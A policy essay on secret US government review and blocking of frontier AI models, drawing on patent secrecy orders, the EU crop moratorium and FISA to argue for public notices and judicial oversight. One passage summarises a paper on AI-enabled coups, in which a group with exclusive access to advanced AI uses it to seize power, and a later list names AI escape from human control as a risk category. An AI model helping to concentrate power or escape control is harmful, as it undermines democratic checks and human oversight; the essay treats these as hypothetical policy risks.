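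Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" officials had cleared for early access to a model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began and five weeks before the date on the framework. If Bot Mutiny's summary of the list is accurate, officials were clearing customers, not just receiving their names. That would support the remark about customer-by-customer approval that reporters attributed to OpenAI's Sam Altman. Bot Mutiny does not name the models in its summary, so some messages may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5 instead.

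Officials said they had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists, and a company can reasonably want to keep its customers' names from competitors. But the government could publish how many customers it turned away without naming any of them. That number would show whether it was really granting permission.

When the standard for refusal is secret, unequal treatment is very hard to show. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the committee that was refused would not know which rule to cite.

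Secrecy also favours companies that have already seen the rules. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large developers have read them and open-source developers mostly have not. This may not matter much yet, because the framework reportedly exempts open-source models, but a small developer cannot read the exemption to see what it covers. CBS News reports that Altman told Axios the review of GPT-6 Astra had been "productive", which is some evidence that the process works for a company that knows the rules.

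Outsiders cannot judge the testers either. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, notes that three agencies share responsibility for setting up the classified tests. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has lost a third of its staff.

A government can publish its safety standard and still keep its tests secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review dangerous models before release. She points out that for decades the US government has published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could compare its product with the published number without learning how a spy agency would try to break the encryption.

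AI has no measure as simple as encryption key length, so officials would have to describe abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in common software without human help. Developers might then build models that fall just short of the description, but a model that truly falls short is less dangerous, and secret tests could catch one that only appears to fall short.

### A hidden order

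The United States has long issued secret orders about technology through its patent system. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Inventors who disobey can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation, but they cannot ask other scientists whether the idea is already well known.

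A secrecy order lasts one year, and the government can renew it a year at a time, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before.

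The latest count is 6,543 secrecy orders in force, for fiscal year 2025. It comes from less authoritative sources, including *Your patent sucks*, an online video about patents. But it is consistent with the official series, because *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online essay with later figures added, reports 102 new orders and 30 removals for the year. The one-year limit on orders has little effect if officials routinely renew them, and on these figures they lifted only about one in 216 of the orders in force when the year began.

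Most of these orders cover inventions the government paid for or owns, so they are less sinister than the total makes them seem. In fiscal 2025, only 18 new orders were imposed on private inventors with no such connection. Still, the Federation of American Scientists noted in its review of the 2018 figures that the government had not released its criteria, so outsiders could not tell how far the secrecy extends.

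Publicity can help get a secrecy order lifted. In 1978 the National Security Agency prompted secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a cheap voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group complained publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months. Inventors who kept quiet, as the law requires, did not have the help of publicity.

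The Act covers only patent applications, so it could not block a model whose developer never sought a patent. But a similar law for AI could stop a company from telling customers why a promised product had disappeared.

Officials can also block a technology without issuing a written order. From late 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. In June 1999, five member governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling and tracing. But the EU never formally adopted a halt, and when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, the EU denied that one existed. It argued that each delay was due to questions about a particular crop.

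A WTO panel reviewed the history of the applications and European officials' statements about them. In 2006 it found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which had caused undue delay. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

Everyone in the seed business knew about the EU's undeclared halt on crop approvals, but courts had no decision to annul and no stated reason to test. Companies could sue over the failure to decide, but that could take years. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 to have an insect-resistant maize approved for European farmers, and an EU court ruled only in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The governments that blocked approvals may well have had voters' support, but by not declaring a moratorium, the EU avoided having to defend one scientifically under trade law.

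In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic, without announcing it publicly, not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Politico revealed the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. The request delayed foreign testing and did not itself block deployment, but it could deprive the public of a second opinion on whether a model was dangerous.

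An unnamed American official told Politico that US systems had to be secure first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with that policy if American officials tested it first. But nobody could check the policy because the government had not published it. Anthropic, which said Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, had not given that model to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee about the missing model earlier in September, before the American request became public.

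Soon afterwards, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that the institute would keep its early access. Publicity may have contributed to the reversal, although the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. The new arrangement does not appear to be public either. Asked how durable it was, Narayan said in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

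### Hidden evidence

When the American government stopped The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the order and the law behind it were public, but much of the evidence was secret. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, said he had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government answered with classified statements. The magazine's lawyers could read the statements after getting security clearances, but could not discuss them with Morland, who knew best where he had found each fact.

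Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a set of building instructions. He still barred its publication because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that wrongly allowing publication could be fatal to everyone. The government's case had credible support from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Two months later, a researcher working for the magazine's side found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The court had not learned about the report from the government, which said it had declassified the document by mistake. Warren kept the ban in place until the government dropped the case that September. The discovery weakened the claim that the information was out of reach, but it did not prove that Morland's article was harmless,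 since a well-organised summary can be more useful than scattered facts.

Something similar could happen with AI. Anthropic was able to compare Fable 5 with weaker models in June 2026 only because it had seen the bypass technique, which officials might instead have kept from it.

Official testing has also become less open. The Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently known as CAISI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press report in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Two former officials said a White House office had asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could soften or bury findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget,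 so the September request would have held back the better-funded of the two. None of this shows that anyone has altered a result. But if the centre called a model dangerous now, outsiders would have less recent work by which to judge its methods.

### Hidden use by the state

Little is publicly known about how American agencies use models that other people cannot get, although some agencies regained access to Mythos 5 in June, before the public regained access to Fable 5. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relying on an Axios report, describes the August framework as placing new models in secure environments where several officials may use them. For 30 days, the companies' own employees face limits on using the models.

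If that second-hand account is right, some officials could have freer use of a new model for a month than most of the people who built it. Limiting staff access may be justified because it makes theft less likely. But it matters whether officials spend the month only testing the model for dangerous abilities, or also use it to break into a foreign network or search a critic's emails. Public evidence doesn't show whether agencies have used a model under review for hacking or surveillance.

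Britain has shown that a government can safely disclose some of its use of frontier models. When Narayan announced the restored access, he also said that frontier models had helped officials find over 1,000 possible security weaknesses in two trial projects, NDTV Profit reports. He gave the purpose and a total, from which an attacker could learn almost nothing.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a more alarming reason to care in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They argue that people who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. AI systems able to do these people's work could remove the need for their cooperation. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems might also use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks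 far better than its opponents could.

These scenarios are hypothetical. They assume that future AI will be able to replace a great many people and that one group can stay well ahead of everyone else. Today several companies build comparable models, and agencies depend on those companies for computers and engineers. The paper also describes a risk from company executives, who would have exclusive access to an unreleased model whether or not the government had blocked it.

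A secret refusal would make it harder to notice the advantage a government gains by using a model it has blocked. If the public knows that officials have blocked a model and still use it, legislators can ask how large that advantage has become. A government could also hide research it had promised other countries it would stop, which is why the treaty drafts rely on inspections.

### The case for keeping secrets

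Publishing the details of a jailbreak may help people who could not have found it themselves, because anyone who reads how to reword a forbidden request can try it within minutes. Security researchers face the same problem with ordinary software, so they commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker and allow time for a fix, often 90 days, before they publish.

Other secrets last longer. Officials need to hide test questions for as long as they use them. An intelligence source could die if his government worked out who had passed on a warning. Occasionally the order itself may need to stay secret for a time. If officials block a model because they have found foreign spies in the developer's network, an announcement would prompt the spies to hide the evidence.

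How much secrecy protects the public also depends on whether anyone can still use the model. If a company has shut the model down for everyone, an attacker who learns its weakness cannot exploit it there, but the same attack may work on other companies' models. If a few customers kept access, the attack could also still work for them. Secrecy therefore matters less after a complete shutdown than after a partial one, and even less once other developers have fixed their own models.

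Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a technique would raise the chance of a $1 billion attack on other models from 2 percent to 5 percent, an expected cost of $30 million. Publication would also let outside experts spot a mistaken shutdown. If there is a 10 percent chance that they would spot one and save users $100 million, the expected benefit is $10 million, so officials should keep the technique secret. Now suppose that a month later other developers have fixed the flaw, and publication would raise the chance of an attack by only 0.2 percentage points. The expected cost falls to $2 million. If the model is still off and the expected benefit is unchanged, officials should publish.

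### Secrets the public has agreed to

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson considers when a democracy may keep secrets from its citizens. Some policies work only if they are secret, yet citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about. He argues that secrecy is legitimate only if the public has had a chance to debate and approve the rule that permits it. For example, voters can decide that the police may use unmarked cars without knowing which cars are unmarked.

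By this test, secret provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act could be legitimate if Congress passed the bill after an open debate. The White House framework does worse, because although the president published an order that made the cyber tests secret, neither he nor Congress put the decision to hide the other rules before the public. The government could reply that Congress approved this kind of secrecy long ago, when it wrote the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. That is a fair legal point, but legislators who agreed to protect military secrets did not agree that officials could use unpublished rules to decide who may buy a commercial product.

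In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen draws a different distinction, between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are hiding something but not what it is, and deep if they don't suspect that anything is being hidden. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

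The White House framework is now a shallow secret, meaning that people know it exists but not what it says. They know its length, its date and which agencies hold it, so they can sue for its release and legislators can demand it. The public also knows roughly how many invention secrecy orders exist, but usually not whose work they cover, so the individual orders are usually deep secrets, ones that outsiders don't know exist. The British testing request was also a deep secret for most people until Politico reported it. Deep secrets are worse for a democracy because people can't challenge a refusal they don't suspect has happened.

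Thompson's and Pozen's tests can give different results. A legislature could openly approve a system of completely secret orders, which might satisfy Thompson's test for the system while leaving each order deeply hidden. So it makes sense to ask for both a public rule and some public sign each time officials use it.

### A notice on the same day

A workable compromise would require officials to publish a short notice on the day they block or delay a model, naming the model, the type of risk, the legal basis and the date the restriction ends. For the directive of 12 June 2026, the notice might have stated that the Commerce Department was suspending foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export law until 26 June, unless it renewed the order, because foreign military intelligence might use the models. Only the end date in this example is invented. Such a notice would have revealed very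 little, because Anthropic announced the shutdown that evening.

Naming the model does the most harm when nobody outside the developer knows it exists. The notice could reveal the company's plans to a rival, damage its reputation over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, and show thieves which laboratory has something worth stealing. Using a code name for an unreleased model could limit the harm, as long as the court and the committee knew which model it referred to. Officials could abuse this by giving every model a code name, so the exception should end when the developer announces the model.

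Officials should choose the type of risk from a short list in the statute, with categories such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from human control and use by a foreign military. An attacker would learn that a model may be useful for cyberattacks, but he probably assumed so already. The greater danger is that officials would select every category or the vaguest one. The list should not include "national security" on its own, and officials who later change the reason should have to publish a new notice.

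Stating the legal basis for a refusal does almost no harm, since the statute is already public. But officials can name a public law and keep their interpretation of it secret. In the Protect Democracy lawsuit, the government identified a draft executive order from May as the record covering the framework's legal authority, then withheld the whole draft. A useful notice would therefore cite the exact provision and explain in a sentence why it applies to the model.

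An end date lets everyone plan, including an attacker who is waiting for the model to return. It fails if renewal becomes automatic, as it largely has with invention secrecy. Each renewal should require a new notice stating the total length of the restriction so far, which would at least make it embarrassing to call an order temporary in its third year.

The duty to publish must cover requests as well as orders, or officials will avoid it by asking companies privately not to deploy. Congress could make an order unenforceable unless a notice is published within 24 hours, and let a judge grant a short extension when publication would alert a spy. That penalty would not work for requests, which are already unenforceable. For those, the law could protect any company or employee who discloses the request, though a company that hopes for government favours may still keep quiet. Under a strict deadline,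 a clerical error could also make an order unenforceable and allow a dangerous model to be released, so a judge should be able to excuse a brief and honest delay.

### What the court and the committee would see

The full evidence would go to a judge and to a legislative committee with members from both parties. This takes time and requires lawyers with security clearances, technical advisers and secure rooms. Every extra reader also makes a leak more likely. Bills before Congress already include reporting duties that would cover part of the committee's share.

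A secret court can fail badly when it hears only one side. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves American intelligence surveillance, began authorising the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records under a law that most readers thought was much narrower. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of the law, which he could not reveal. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it.

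Judges and legislators both knew about that programme, yet it continued for years. Congress responded in 2015 by letting the surveillance court hear from independent lawyers. A court that reviews AI refusals should appoint such a lawyer in every disputed case. One of the developer's engineers should also see the technical evidence, because a lawyer alone cannot tell whether a weaker model would do the same thing. Officials could still withhold the name of a human source. The judge should publish any ruling on what the law means, even if the facts stay sealed.

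Committee members from the president's party may not want to embarrass him, and the other members may not be free to share their concerns with voters. Any member should at least be able to announce an objection to an order without revealing the secret reasons for it.

### Releasing the rest later

Much of the evidence becomes harmless to publish once developers have fixed the flaw or better models have replaced the old one. A rule could require officials to publish the file 90 days after a fix, and within two years in any case, unless a judge agreed to protect particular passages for longer. Staff would have to check each document and might miss a detail that still works against another model. Disclosure could also come too late to help the developer, though it would help people judge the next refusal.

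A promise to answer requests "in due course" would achieve much less. US Central Command takes an average of 1,011 days to process a freedom-of-information request, and the State Department about 564, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The Justice Department agreed to speed up the foundation's request for a legal memo about a jet that Qatar gave to the Trump administration, but still estimated a wait of 620 days. Release should therefore happen by default, and officials should have to apply for more time.

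### Disclosing continued state use

The notice should also state whether any part of the government still has the model, and for what general purpose. Officials could list the purpose as testing, defending the government's own systems, or intelligence or military operations. The committee would receive the names of the agencies, the number of users and a record of what they did with the model.

This disclosure might do more harm than the rest of the notice. A foreign government that learned of an intelligence use might strengthen its defences or speed up its own programme. Officials may also have a lawful use that they cannot describe even in general terms. A judge could then let them leave out the purpose, but they should still have to admit that the state has kept the model.

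An agency could easily abuse the categories by calling an operation a "test", or by letting a contractor run the model and reporting that no official had used it. To prevent this, the record of use would have to cover contractors, and an inspector outside the agency would have to compare it with the developer's logs. That comparison works only while the model runs on the developer's servers. If an agency has its own copy on a classified network, as the Pentagon did with Claude, the developer may have no logs to compare, and the inspector would need access to the network.
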